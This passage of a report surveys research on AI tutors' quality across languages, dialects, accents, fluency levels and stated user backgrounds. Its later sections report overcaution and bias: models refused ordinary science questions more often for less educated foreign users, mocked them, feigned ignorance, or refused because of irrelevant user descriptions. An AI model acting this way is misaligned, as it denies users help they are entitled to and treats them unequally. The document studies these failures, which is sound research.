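| Simple word problems (SVAMP), working, five attempts | 87.0% | 76.9% | 74.9% | 68.6% |
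| College mathematics, program, five attempts | 56.6% | 48.7% | 51.9% | 42.1% |

Asking the model to work step by step, with five attempts, narrowed the Luxembourgish gap on the simple word problems from 37 points to 18. A developer who saved money by asking only for the answer would therefore disadvantage Luxembourgish speakers most. The step-by-step method costs more in every language, and Luxembourgish replies already took longer and used more tokens than English ones.

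Some of the gap may come from the test. A loss of 16 to 18 points on grade-school problems is surprisingly large for German and French, which are well-resourced languages. When Tonga and colleagues tested Llama 3.3 70B on a translated subset of the same problems, it solved 93.6% in English and 88.8% in German, a loss of only 4.8 points. Colbus and Hosseini-Kivanani acknowledge that translation, or the way their program extracted final answers, may have affected their results. Scores in Luxembourgish were still well below those in German and French, which went through the same process.

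In *Facts Do Care About Your Language*, Berman, Kansal and Liu tested two sizes of Llama 3.1 on short factual questions from middle and high school, such as what causes the seasons. They listed the words that a good answer should contain ("tilt" and "axis" for the seasons), and bilingual evaluators checked the replies for these words. The evaluators also rated each reply from 1 (nothing incorrect) to 3 (clearly incorrect).

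| Language | Expected words, 8B model | Expected words, 70B model | Incorrectness, 8B model | Incorrectness, 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 94.4% | 97.5% | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Farsi | – | 87.4% | – | 1.06 |
| Hindi | 51.2% | 77.3% | 1.50 | 1.13 |
| Hebrew | 27.3% | 69.3% | 1.93 | 1.44 |

The larger model's Hindi replies contained hardly more errors than its English ones but omitted nearly a quarter of the expected words, which a student might not notice. In Hebrew it also made more errors. The smaller model, the kind a school might run on its own equipment, was considerably worse in both languages. With only 54 questions, the smaller differences may not mean much.

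Longer answers show a similar ordering. *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) used a model to grade replies to open-ended questions, and found those in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew consistently worse than those in English, Chinese and Brazilian Portuguese. To check whether the grader was biased towards English, the researchers translated some English replies into Hindi and some Hindi replies into English and had them graded again. The language of the reply did not affect the score, so the Hindi replies do seem to have been worse.

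### Why quality falls

The amount of training text explains a good deal of the difference between languages. Telugu has the smallest share of Common Crawl among the languages that Gupta and colleagues tested, and the lowest average score. But quality does not rise steadily with the share. Ukrainian's share is about three times Hindi's (0.62% vs. 0.20%), yet GPT-4o tutored almost equally well in both. Its score in Telugu, which has a 0.02% share, was 40 points lower. These results are consistent with a threshold above which more text makes little difference to a tutoring conversation, but seven languages are too few to establish one.

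Czech does not fit this pattern, because GPT-4o tutored slightly worse in it than in Telugu even though Czech has at least five times Telugu's share. Besides the switches in formality, Gupta and colleagues suggest that Czech classrooms use particular language that is probably rare on the web. A model could be trained on millions of Czech news articles but few examples of how Czech teachers talk to children.

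The number of speakers is a poorer guide to quality. *Facts Do Care About Your Language* reports a moderate correlation (0.46 for the larger model) between a language's number of speakers and how many expected words the replies contained. But Farsi did better than Hindi, even though it has a third as many speakers by the same count. Farsi's share of Common Crawl is nearly four times Hindi's, which seems the more likely explanation.

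A student may also get a poor answer in one language to a question that the model can answer correctly in another. *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry* (Aggarwal, Tanmay and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of 10,000 facts about countries in 13 languages, and found that models often could not recall a fact in one language although they gave it correctly in another.

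One plausible explanation is that the model does much of its reasoning through English. It has to interpret the Telugu question, work out the answer using what it learned mainly from English text, and write the answer in Telugu. It can fail when interpreting the question or when writing the answer. This would explain why giving instructions in English and having the model work in English often help. It would also explain why switching languages hurts performance less when the model picks a misconception from a list than when it holds a conversation. To pick from a list, the model only has to understand the Telugu and output a letter, while a conversation requires new Telugu sentences at every turn. These experiments measured only what the models wrote, so they support this explanation only indirectly.

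Developers often make up for the shortage of text with translations, which introduce errors. Gupta and colleagues read a sample of their machine-translated questions and found that the Hindi used the word for a circle where "round" meant approximating a number, and the word for a possession where "property" meant a mathematical property. The Czech dropped the "co" from "co-interior angles". These were test questions, but the same mistakes in training text would teach a tutor the wrong mathematical vocabulary.

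### Why preference training was not enough

In *AFRILANGTUTOR*, Belay, Nahin and colleagues (2026) tried to address the shortage of training text for ten African languages, including Amharic, Hausa, Swahili, Yoruba and Zulu. Some of these languages have less than 0.01% as many documents as English in widely used training collections. Far more languages have dictionaries than large collections of text, so the team assembled 194,792 dictionary entries, had native speakers check them, and used Gemini 2.5 Pro to turn them into lessons.

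The researchers trained Llama 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B by fine-tuning, which teaches a model to reproduce complete tutoring dialogues word by word, and by preference training, which uses pairs of good and bad replies. The scores below, from 0 to 100, measure how much of a reference answer's wording appears in the model's reply.

| Training | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.5 | 26.8 |
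| Preference training only | 25.9 | 28.1 |
| Fine-tuning only | 28.5 | 34.0 |
| Fine-tuning, then preference training | 30.0 | 35.9 |

Preference training alone achieved little, because it mainly teaches a model to choose among replies it could already produce. If a model has learned little Tigrinya, all its replies are poor, and learning to prefer the best of them does not teach it the words it lacks. Preference training added 1.5 and 1.9 points after fine-tuning, compared with 0.4 and 1.3 without fine-tuning. Developers commonly use preference training to teach models good tutoring, so it may help least in the languages where tutoring most needs to improve.

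Training on more text in a language was not enough by itself either. Models that other developers had trained further on African languages scored between 32% and 41% with a model judge, compared with 58.5% and 59.9% for the ordinary Llama and Gemma models. Belay and colleagues attribute this partly to a mismatch with the task. Their tutor teaches languages such as Yoruba to beginners who speak English, and explains everything in English. Its scores are therefore weak evidence of how well a model would teach fractions to a child who speaks Yoruba at home.

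The measures also rank the trained models differently. Gemma's wording was closer to the reference answers, but the judge scored Llama higher, at 69.9% to 65.9%. The judge may be more accurate, because a tutor can explain a word well without using the expected phrases. However, the judge is also a language model, and may be unreliable in languages with little text.

### The leading models of late 2026

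Developers have since greatly narrowed the gap in general knowledge. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* gives scores on Global-MMLU, a translated set of multiple-choice questions on school, university and professional subjects, as a percentage of each model's score in English. The table compares some of these scores with figures Anthropic published for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model in Gupta and colleagues' study, and later for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

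| Language | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 95.4% | 97.2% | 98.3% | 96.6% | 99.6% |
| Hindi | 94.2% | 96.7% | 98.5% | 96.6% | 99.4% |
| Bengali | 92.4% | 95.4% | 97.2% | 95.4% | 99.2% |
| Swahili | 89.2% | 91.1% | 96.9% | 94.0% | 99.2% |
| Yoruba | 76.7% | 79.7% | 93.6% | 87.0% | 98.5% |

The older figures come from a different translation of the questions, and the new ones use the longest reasoning setting, so the columns are not strictly comparable. But the improvement in Yoruba is too large for those changes alone to explain. Haiku, the smallest model in the current table, has improved most. Its previous version, Haiku 4.5, reached only 52.7% of its English score in Yoruba.

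A tutor built on a cheaper model would still be noticeably worse in some languages. For illustration, assume that Haiku 5.5 and Fable 5.2 each answer 90% of the questions correctly in English. Haiku 5.5 would then answer 78.3% correctly in Yoruba, making more than twice as many mistakes as in English, while Fable 5.2 would make only about 14% more mistakes in Yoruba than in English.

New models do not always improve in every language. Slator's *ChatGPT5 Multilingual Performance*, a trade-press report on OpenAI's 2025 model GPT-5, reports that the model's main version scored marginally below the earlier o3 in every language tested. The version that reasons at length scored slightly better than o3 in Swahili, Yoruba and several Asian languages, and slightly worse in several European ones.

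Published scores also cover the better-served languages. Anthropic's table includes 14 languages besides English, though Global-MMLU covers 42. Apart from Arabic, the only African languages in the table are Swahili and Yoruba. *IrokoBench* (2024) tested models in 16 African languages using human translations, and the models did best in Swahili, probably because developers use it so often as a benchmark. Good results in Swahili are therefore weak evidence that a model will do well in Lingala or Tigrinya.

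Anthropic's table includes only two of the six other languages that Gupta and colleagues tested, Hindi and Arabic, and tutoring was not worst in either. The questions behind the table are also multiple-choice, like the misconceptions task, on which the 2025 models already did almost equally well across languages. GPT-4o scored 95.2% on misconceptions in Telugu but only 50.1% on tutoring, so a model can do almost equally well across languages on multiple-choice questions and still tutor much worse in some of them.

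The best models have nearly closed the 2025 gap in general knowledge in the languages that developers report, but smaller models still have one. The gap in tutoring has probably narrowed too, since models that write better Telugu should confuse students less, but nobody seems to have shown this. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, a survey from October 2026, treats it as an open question whether a tutor's way of teaching carries over from one language to another, and cites Gupta and colleagues as evidence that reliability is uneven. It recommends testing whether a tutor working in a different language still diagnoses mistakes, supports the student in steps, withholds the answer and adapts. A first attempt need not be expensive, since Gupta and colleagues released their data and code and spent about $1,810 running all six models on all four tasks.

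## Dialects, accents and non-native English

Students who write in English can also get worse help if they use a dialect or English is their second language. Researchers isolate this effect by changing only the form of a message, without identifying its writer. Dialect grammar usually lowers a model's accuracy by a few percentage points, much less than a switch from English to Telugu can. The gaps in speech recognition are far larger, which matters for any tutor that students speak to.

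### Dialect grammar and right answers

In *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025) used software to rewrite test questions in six varieties of English, leaving the answer options unchanged. The software applies documented grammar rules, so "She is always studying" becomes "She always be studying" in African American English. The questions came from BoolQ (yes/no questions that people typed into Google), SciQ (science exam questions) and MMLU (questions on 57 academic and professional subjects). The table shows the accuracy of GPT-4o-mini, the strongest of the three models tested.

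| Variety of English | BoolQ | SciQ | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 87.7% | 97.7% | 71.5% |
| Chicano | 87.3% | 97.6% | 70.8% |
| Appalachian | 86.4% | 97.2% | 70.5% |
| Southern | 85.9% | 97.2% | 70.2% |
| African American | 85.9% | 97.0% | 69.7% |
| Indian | 85.4% | 96.5% | 68.9% |
| Singaporean | 84.6% | 96.1% | 68.7% |

The losses are small but consistent. The largest relative increase in errors was in science, where GPT-4o-mini got 3.9% of questions wrong in Singaporean English and 2.3% in standard English. The two smaller models, Gemma 2B and Mistral 7B, lost up to 4.8 and 5.6 points respectively.

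Pan and colleagues' headline figure, a drop of up to 20%, covers only questions that a model had answered correctly in standard English, so the model's score can only fall. Gemma 2B lost 21.6% of its correct MMLU answers in Singaporean English, but its overall accuracy stayed at 34.1% because it gained about as many on questions it had got wrong in standard English. A model that scores 34% on four-option questions is often guessing, and almost any rewording will change some of its guesses.

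Some grammatical features do more damage than others. The next table gives the change in accuracy on the questions where each feature could appear.

| Feature | Varieties | Questions | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "it is" for "there is" | African American, Appalachian, Singaporean | 1,629 | −3.1 points |
| "can or not?" at the end | Singaporean | 3,759 | −3.0 points |
| Phrase moved to the front | Indian | 14,760 | −1.8 points |
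| "y'all" for "you" | African American, Appalachian, Southern | 1,377 | −1.3 points |
| Missing preposition | Singaporean | 28,036 | −1.2 points |
| "ain't" for "isn't" | African American, Appalachian, Southern | 882 | −1.1 points |
| Missing "is" before a noun phrase | African American, Singaporean | 5,911 | −1.0 points |
| Missing "a" or "an" | Indian, Singaporean | 9,671 | −0.3 points |

One of the printed examples could easily come up in a mathematics lesson. GPT-4o-mini correctly picked 5/10 when asked which fraction is greater than 2/5. When the question left out "is", it picked 4/10, which equals 2/5.

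Pan and colleagues say that three features ("it" for "there", "y'all" and the missing "is") explain most of the loss in several dialects, but this is true only of questions where the feature can appear. "It" for "there" fits about 5% of all questions, so it lowers overall accuracy by only about 0.15 points. Based on the published counts, the three features together would lower overall accuracy by about 0.4 points, roughly a quarter of the average loss in African American English. Training a model on a few features would help, but most of the gap would probably remain.

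Using software to rewrite questions in a dialect may understate the dialect's effect. Pan and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Lin and colleagues in which models lost more accuracy on questions that speakers of African American English had rewritten themselves. Software can also exaggerate the effect by using dialect features at the highest density on record. *Lost in the Request* (2026), which tested AI agents that handle email, did this deliberately to create a worst case, and dialect lowered results on all three of its benchmarks. The model that scored best on ordinary requests was also the one whose results changed significantly under the most kinds of rewording.

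### Dialects of Vietnamese

In *How Robust Are LLMs to Vietnamese Dialects?*, Tran, Chau and colleagues (2026) avoided artificial dialect by having people from six regions rewrite 400 items of standard Vietnamese. Across ten models, accuracy fell by an average of 2.82 percentage points. It fell by 6.17 points in the dialects of the central provinces from Quang Binh to Hue, but rose by 0.42 points in the northern dialects, which are closest to the written standard.

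As in the tests across languages, small models' scores fell most. GPT-4o lost about one point on average. On multiple-choice reading questions from school literature, it scored 94% in standard Vietnamese and 93% or 94% in every dialect, while Qwen2.5 3B fell from 92% to 84% in the hardest dialect. Each task had only 100 questions, so one point is a single question. The losses may be larger than in everyday use because Tran and colleagues chose sentences rich in dialect words. Reviewers also judged that only 72% of the rewrites fully preserved the meaning.

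### Judgements about the writer

A model can understand a dialect well and still show bias against the people who write it. Hofmann and colleagues (2024) inserted tweets in African American or standard English into sentences such as "A person who says … is …" and asked models to complete them. The models attached more negative traits to the African American versions, although nothing mentioned race, and neither larger models nor training on human feedback solved the problem. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) describes this work and reports that Bui and colleagues found a similar prejudice against German dialects.

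Newer models still show this bias. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, on short texts with the same content in both varieties. All 19 were less likely to describe the African American version as the work of an educated speaker, by 69 percentage points on average. Sixteen also rated its writer as less intelligent, by 18 points. Törnberg used only 15 pairs of texts for these questions and filled them with dialect features, so the gaps may differ in size in ordinary writing.

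Kondapally and colleagues had three models rate 2,019 pairs of tweets with the same meaning for traits such as intelligence and articulateness. The bias was larger for most traits when the models saw both tweets at once, and for DeepSeek-V3 the average effect was about 50% larger. Training one of the models to give both versions equal scores reduced the bias on some traits but increased it on others.

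None of these experiments involved a tutor marking a student's work. Such prejudice could affect an essay mark, or a decision about who is ready for harder material, much more easily than the marking of an arithmetic answer. Until someone tests this directly, a school has good reason not to let a model rank students' essays side by side.

### A preference for standard English

A tutor that helps with writing often continues or edits a student's sentences. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested what six open models with 14 to 70 billion parameters tend to write next, using 17,479 real tweets in African American English and their standard English translations. For example, a model could continue "But I ain't doing no dishes" with "Imma stay in my room" or "I'm going to stay in my room".

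All six models assigned a higher probability to standard English continuations, even after text in African American English, partly because forms like "Imma" are rare in training text. When the researchers asked the models to choose between the two continuations, most still favored the standard one, but DeepSeek-R1 was close to 50% and Gemma 3 picked the African American English one 63.4% of the time. In every model, the preference for standard English was strongest with double negatives such as "ain't nobody".

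The researchers then tried to reduce the preference by steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it runs, without retraining it. A model processes text in layers, and its state at each layer is a long list of numbers. For each layer, the researchers averaged the difference between the states produced by African American and standard versions of the same text to get a direction, *v*. They then picked the four layers that most affected the preference and replaced each state *h* in those layers with *h* + *βwv*, where *w* is the layer's weight and *β* is the overall strength.

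The table shows how often each model chose the continuation that matched the dialect of the text, on a separate set of 2,000 pairs.

| Model | African American text, before steering | African American text, after steering | Standard text, before steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 | 32.6% | 56.9% | 79.7% |
| Phi-4 | 39.3% | 58.3% | 89.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 29.5% | 50.1% | 88.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B) | 43.8% | 66.2% | 75.5% |
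| Gemma 3 | 42.9% | 61.0% | 82.9% |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 41.3% | 65.4% | 88.6% |

Steering raised dialect matching by 18 to 24 points, about twice the gain from ordinary fine-tuning, and changed the results on standard text by no more than three points. Even after steering, every model matched standard text more often than the dialect. Before steering, Gemma 3 matched the dialect 42.9% of the time in this test, compared with 63.4% in the earlier one, so the exact percentages depend a good deal on the sample.

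The same six models often misjudged the mood of posts. Even after the researchers controlled for translation errors, the models gave 13% to 48% of posts a different label (positive, negative or neutral) when the posts were in standard English. A tutor that tries to detect frustration could therefore respond differently to two students who feel the same but write in different dialects.

### Less fluent English

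In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) examined how a writer's fluency in English affects a chatbot's reply. They collected requests that people had sent to chatbots in Chinese and used a model to translate each one into English at several levels of skill. The resulting dataset, FABLE, varies the quality of content, organisation, vocabulary, grammar, and mechanics (spelling and punctuation), each from 1 (very poor) to 4 (excellent). One request at the lowest level begins "Your foreign friend want to introduce Chinese food to classmate".

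The researchers gave the same 5,000 variants to 34 open-weight models. A model judge then scored each reply from 1 to 5 against a clean translation of the request, without access to the clumsy English.

The models seldom copied spelling or grammar mistakes into their replies. But in a further test of three models, requests with thin content, weak organisation or limited vocabulary got replies with the same weaknesses. Overall quality was also lower for weaker requests, and each one-level rise in one dimension of the request went with a rise of 0.04 to 0.14 points in the quality of the reply. These estimates cover four dimensions and leave out organisation, because its scores overlapped too much with the others to separate its effect.

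The four dimensions have effects ranging from 0.04 to 0.14 points per level. If the effect is the same at every level, raising one dimension from the lowest level to the highest, a change of three levels, adds 0.12 to 0.42 points. A student who struggles with one dimension will often struggle with the rest. The four effects add up to between 0.26 and 0.46 points per level, so raising all four from lowest to highest would add 0.78 to 1.38 points on a five-point scale. By comparison, a model ten times larger scored only about 0.21 points higher.

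Part of this penalty comes from vague ideas rather than poor English. Requests at the lowest level of content are vague and undeveloped, which makes them harder to answer well whoever writes them. When Zhou and colleagues compared pairs of requests with similar meanings, better grammar went with slightly worse replies, while better content, vocabulary and mechanics still helped. A tutor should therefore check what a student means before it answers.

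FABLE covers only the first reply to writing tasks such as emails, stories and editing. A student could ask again, but that would take up more of the lesson. The results may differ for people whose first language is not Chinese, and they rest on a model judge that agreed only moderately with human raters. Even so, they show that models can give weaker replies without being given a user biography, which Poole-Dayan and colleagues supplied.

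### When a tutor has to listen

Voice tutors appeal most to young children and to students who speak a language they seldom write. Most convert speech to text before a language model responds, and any mistake at that stage becomes part of the question. The usual measure is the word error rate:

(words replaced + words missed + words added) / words actually spoken

If a child says "a third of twelve is four" and the software transcribes it as "a bird of twelve is for", two of the six words are wrong, an error rate of 33%, and the tutor receives neither the fraction nor the answer. The rate can exceed 100% when the software adds many words.

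Speech recognition has improved for speakers of every background, but often more for some than for others. A 2020 study by Koenecke and colleagues, cited in *TRIDENT* (2025), found average error rates of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for White speakers across five commercial systems. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) reports rates of 8.5% for Black speakers and 2.8% for White speakers with the larger version of Alibaba's Qwen3-ASR. The gap is much smaller than in 2020 in percentage points but larger as a ratio (3.0 compared with 1.8), although the recordings differ. OpenAI's Whisper large-v3 had nearly equal rates, at 10.2% and 9.4%, but Qwen still made fewer errors for Black speakers. Regional accent also made a large difference to Whisper's error rate, which was 3.6% for Canadian accents, 7.5% for American, 13.0% for African and 19.0% for Indian.

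Training a speech recogniser on recordings of a language variety can close much of the gap in accuracy. *TRIDENT* cites work on Jamaican Patois in which Whisper's largest version had an error rate of 89%, while a smaller version fine-tuned on Patois recordings had 30%. The same work fitted a formula in which the error rate is proportional to *M*^−0.255 × *D*^−0.269, where *M* is the size of the model and *D* the amount of data. *TRIDENT* takes this to favour more data over a larger model, but the exponents are almost equal, so doubling the data would cut errors by about 17% and doubling the model's size by about 16%. Adding data does, however, keep the model small and cheap to run.

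### Children's speech

Developers train most speech recognisers on adults, and children pronounce words less consistently. *End-to-End Joint ASR and Speaker Role Diarization with Child-Adult Interactions* (2026) found markedly higher error rates for children than for adults in the same recordings, so poor microphones or noisy rooms cannot fully explain the gap.

Noise also matters a great deal. In *Transcribing Children's Speech*, Lathouwers, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested nine recognisers on Dutch children. The best one, which they had fine-tuned on children's speech, had an error rate of 5.54% on clean recordings of children aged 7 to 11 and 70.37% on noisier recordings of third-graders who were still learning to read. Noise was not the only difficulty, because the third-graders mostly read single words and often broke them up or spelled them out.

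A reading tutor can work around some of these errors. Lathouwers and colleagues accepted a recording as correct only when the transcript exactly matched the text. This rule accepted 42.0% of the clean recordings and 18.1% of the noisy ones, and at least 98.3% of those acceptances were right. A tutor could safely praise the child in those cases. When the transcript doesn't match, the tutor should ask the child to read again instead of announcing a mistake.

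Published scores can make speech recognisers look better prepared for tutoring than they are. A widely used test set, My Science Tutor, contains conversations between a virtual tutor and American students in grades 3 to 5. *A Temporal-Envelope Frontend with Learnable Per-Channel Energy Normalization for Whisper-Based Children's ASR* (2026) follows an established procedure for cleaning this data, which removes poor recordings and answers of fewer than three words. In a real lesson, a student's whole answer may be "four" or "a half".

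### African languages

Most speech recognisers are still unusable in most African languages. *PazaBench* (Muchai, Mwangi and colleagues, 2026) tested 52 recognisers on 39 languages. The best had median word error rates of 32% to 34%. Eleven models stayed below 55%, but the twelfth had a rate of 96%. Nineteen of the 52 were trained only on English, and nobody would choose them for this purpose. But the good models were nearly all versions of one system, Omnilingual ASR, and its smallest and fastest version had a word error rate of 54%.

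Results also vary widely between languages. In *AfriVox-v2*, Awobade, Ashungafac and Olatunji (2026) tested unscripted speech, which is closer to a tutoring session than reading aloud is. Their company, Intron Health, makes Sahara-v2, one of the systems in the table.

| Language | Omnilingual (7B, fast version) | Gemini 3 Flash | Sahara-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 7.8% | 7.6% | 7.1% |
| Kinyarwanda | 10.4% | 16.5% | 6.6% |
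| Zulu | 20.2% | 23.7% | 25.6% |
| Yoruba | 36.1% | 29.6% | 27.1% |
| Hausa | 50.2% | 26.9% | 28.5% |
| Igbo | 45.9% | 42.5% | 28.7% |
| Fulani | 55.7% | 72.9% | 35.2% |

All three systems would probably serve a Swahili speaker adequately, but an Igbo speaker would need the regional one, which still gets more than a quarter of the words wrong. In sentences with numbers, which matter most in mathematics, average error rates were 31% for Gemini and 20% for Sahara.

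Word error rates can overstate how poorly a speech recognition system performs, because a single wrong sound feature is enough to make a whole word count as an error. *Linguistically Informed Evaluation of Multilingual ASR for African Languages* (Chen, Adeleke and Downey, 2026) reports that a system with a 79% word error rate in Yoruba got only 15% of the individual sound features wrong. A language model might be able to work out the intended word when the transcription is almost right. But tones were the hardest feature to recognise, and changing the tone of a Yoruba word can turn it into another word.

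Recognisers trained for a particular language usually do better than small general models. *Benchmarking and Domain Adaptation of Automatic Speech Recognition (ASR) for Adolescent Health* (2026) tested both kinds on Twi, Ewe and Dagbani. Google's Gemma 3n had error rates above 100% in all three languages, while recognisers built for each language had rates of 54% to 75%. *WaxalNet* (2026) fine-tuned recognisers on spontaneous speech in 19 African languages. The model with the best average result got under 3% of characters wrong in Luganda but over 23% in Ikposo.

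Children who speak these languages face both problems at once, and recordings of them are scarce. *Speech Recognition for Automatically Assessing Afrikaans and isiXhosa Preschool Oral Narratives* (2025) was limited to five minutes of transcribed stories. *Building an ASR Solution for Training and Assessing Children's Reading* (2026) describes offline recognition being developed for children who read aloud in Bambara, and reports that earlier work on Bambara did not cover children.

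### Whether a tutor should correct dialect

Many students who speak a dialect at home must write standard English in exams and job applications. If a tutor never mentions the standard form, they may first learn of it from an examiner. Not knowing it may become a greater disadvantage as employers use AI to screen applicants, since all 19 models in Törnberg's study rated writers of African American English as less employable.

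The case against correcting African American English is that the dialect is not a mistake, and changing "she be working" to "she is working" loses the meaning that she works habitually. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* cites research in which Black users found such corrections hurtful, and other research in which they wanted to choose when a model uses the dialect.

These arguments mostly concern different lessons, so they conflict less than they seem to. In mathematics or science, the tutor should respond to the student's idea without correcting the grammar. In a lesson on formal writing, it can explain that an exam essay calls for "she usually works", and that "she be working" is correct in another variety of English. Silently rewriting the sentence is the worst option, because it replaces the student's voice without teaching the standard form. Second-language learners may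 want more correction, so it makes sense for the tutor to ask them.

A tutor can only follow this policy if it can tell a dialect feature from a mistake. *DialectLLM* (2026) found that even leading 2025 models, such as Claude Opus 4.1, struggled to identify varieties such as Nigerian and Philippine English. Telling the model which dialect a student speaks might help, but in Kondapally and colleagues' side-by-side comparisons, naming the dialect increased the bias of two of the three models.

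Replying in a student's dialect is harder to justify than understanding it. In *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, Dunlap and McCoy (2026) asked three models to write in African American English and found that the results reproduced stereotypes about African Americans. A tutor can understand "she be working", answer in plain standard English, and use the dialect only if the student asks for it.

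## Answers that change with what the tutor knows about the student

Two students can type the same words and get different answers, because a tutor often has other information about them. A student may have mentioned their background earlier, a school's software may pass on grades or a language-learner label, and a tutor with memory stores notes from past conversations. The software usually puts this information before the question in the model's input. Researchers can test its effect by keeping the question or essay fixed and changing only the description of the student.

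### Biographies before exam questions

In the biography experiment described earlier, Poole-Dayan and colleagues used 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ and 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. For comparison, they asked the same questions with no biography. One biography described a neuroscientist in Boston with a Harvard doctorate. Another described Alexei, who had little schooling and spent his days fishing and repairing cars in a Russian village. A reply counted as a refusal if the model chose none of the answer options.

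| Description of the user | Claude 3 Opus refused | GPT-4 refused | Llama 3 (8B) refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.61% | 0.19% | 1.95% |
| American, highly educated | 3.32% | 0.05% | 1.16% |
| American, less educated | 3.01% | 0.02% | 1.55% |
| Foreign, highly educated | 3.77% | 0.02% | 0.60% |
| Foreign, less educated | 10.9% | 0.03% | 1.83% |

Claude's refusals tripled for less educated foreign users, who were also non-native speakers of English. Little schooling or a foreign background alone made almost no difference, and the other two models' refusals did not rise in this way. Some of Claude's refusals were on ordinary school biology. For example, it refused to tell one less educated user when ovulation usually occurs, on the grounds that the question had nothing to do with fishing, cars or village life, but it answered correctly for other users.

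To isolate the effect of schooling, the researchers also wrote pairs of biographies with the same hobbies and very similar wording but different levels of education. The table shows accuracy on the science questions.

| Description of the user | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 | Llama 3 (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.6% | 96.2% | 88.7% |
| American, highly educated | 94.1% | 95.4% | 67.4% |
| American, less educated | 91.7% | 96.2% | 74.3% |
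| Iranian, highly educated | 94.8% | 96.0% | 77.0% |
| Iranian, less educated | 69.3% | 95.4% | 66.0% |

When given no user biography, Claude failed to give the right answer to 4.4% of the questions. For the less educated Iranian user, it failed on 30.7%, seven times as many, and its accuracy on TruthfulQA fell from 78.2% to 66.2%. GPT-4's results hardly changed in this comparison, though its accuracy on the science questions fell by two to three points with another set of less educated users.

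Llama's results look more like distraction than prejudice. Its score on the science questions fell by at least 11 points with every biography, and it did worse for the highly educated American than for the less educated one. The same biographies slightly raised its score on TruthfulQA.

The researchers also read the refusals and found condescending, patronising or mocking language in 43.74% of Claude's refusals to less educated users. The share was below 1% for Claude's refusals to highly educated users and for the other models' refusals. If the 43.74% share was similar for the group that Claude refused most often, about one in twenty of that group's questions got such a refusal. A correct answer could also be mocking. When Alexei asked what to call a diagram that shows values as bars, Claude correctly named the bar graph, but in imitation broken English.

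Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that preference training is partly responsible. People who know little about a topic may prefer replies that confirm what they already believe, so a model could learn to give less accurate answers to users who seem less educated. Training may also discourage a model from answering someone it might mislead, which would explain why Claude withheld answers from some users that it gave to others. The researchers did not compare the models before and after preference training, so they could not test either idea. GPT-4 also had preference training but showed little of the problem, so the details of the training must matter.

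The study appeared in conference proceedings in March 2026, but it tested models from 2024. Its biographies may exaggerate stereotypes, and all its questions were in English.

### Similar tests on newer models

Several later studies used newer models but also changed the design, so they can't show exactly how much of the effect remains. In *Who's Asking?*, Akpinar, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave six models factual questions preceded by descriptions of the user, many of them irrelevant to the question. The table shows results for four of the models on general trivia and biomedical research questions.

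| Model | Trivia, no description | Trivia, unrelated description | Biomedical, no description | Biomedical, unrelated description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 87.6% | 60.0% | 40.2% | 18.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 92.8% | 92.3% | 53.2% | 44.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 89.1% | 88.3% | 49.4% | 45.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93.3% | 93.3% | 45.1% | 41.8% |

The three newer models were almost unaffected on trivia but still lost three to nine points on the biomedical questions. In these tests, the models were also told to answer objectively. Without that instruction, the loss was often larger.

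The researchers examined 2,000 questions on which an unrelated description of the user had changed whether the answer was correct. In 868 cases the model claimed not to know something that it had answered without the description, and in 206 it refused because the question seemed irrelevant to the user. When a user described as a safecracker asked which country's parliament is called the Vouli, one model replied that it could not help with illegal activities.

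Claude 3.5 Sonnet was also much less patronising than Claude 3 Sonnet, which often lectured users whose description made them sound credulous.

Some newer models still refuse some users more often than others based on the identity they state. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, had two open models finish sentences from Wikipedia about gender, race, religion and politics. Google's Gemma 3 was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse when the user claimed to be a Black man than when he claimed to be a white man. Alibaba's Qwen 3 never refused. Nearly 98% of Gemma's refusals across the whole experiment were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt, so a search for outright refusals would have missed them.

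*EduFair-Bench* (Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues, 2026) tested whole tutoring conversations in mathematics, physics and chemistry. The researchers told five AI tutors, including GPT-5-mini, about the student's gender, income, first language or immigration background. The same small language model always played the student. A model then judged whether each tutor found mistakes, broke problems into steps, and corrected the student without discouragement or false praise.

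For each question, the researchers compared the tutor's scores under two descriptions and ranked the differences by size. They then calculated *r* = (*W*⁺ − *W*⁻)/(*W*⁺ + *W*⁻), where *W*⁺ is the sum of the ranks for questions where the tutor scored higher under one description, and *W*⁻ is the sum for questions where it scored higher under the other. An *r* of 0 means neither description had an overall advantage, and 1 or −1 means the same one always did better. They treated an *r* above 0.10 or below −0.10 as meaningful.

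The largest gaps were in physics, by first language and immigration. The first-language gap was 0.28 for a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.21 for GPT-5-mini. Gaps by gender and income were smaller. One version of Qwen 2.5 trained to tutor had a larger first-language gap than the original model in all three subjects, and in mathematics the gap rose from 0.07 to 0.14.

These figures are averages of the absolute value of *r*, so they show that tutoring differed but not which students received worse tutoring. Random variation also inflates them. With the 150 questions in GPT-5-mini's physics test, chance alone would produce an average of about 0.08 or more, so only the larger gaps are convincing.

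### Different feedback on the same essay

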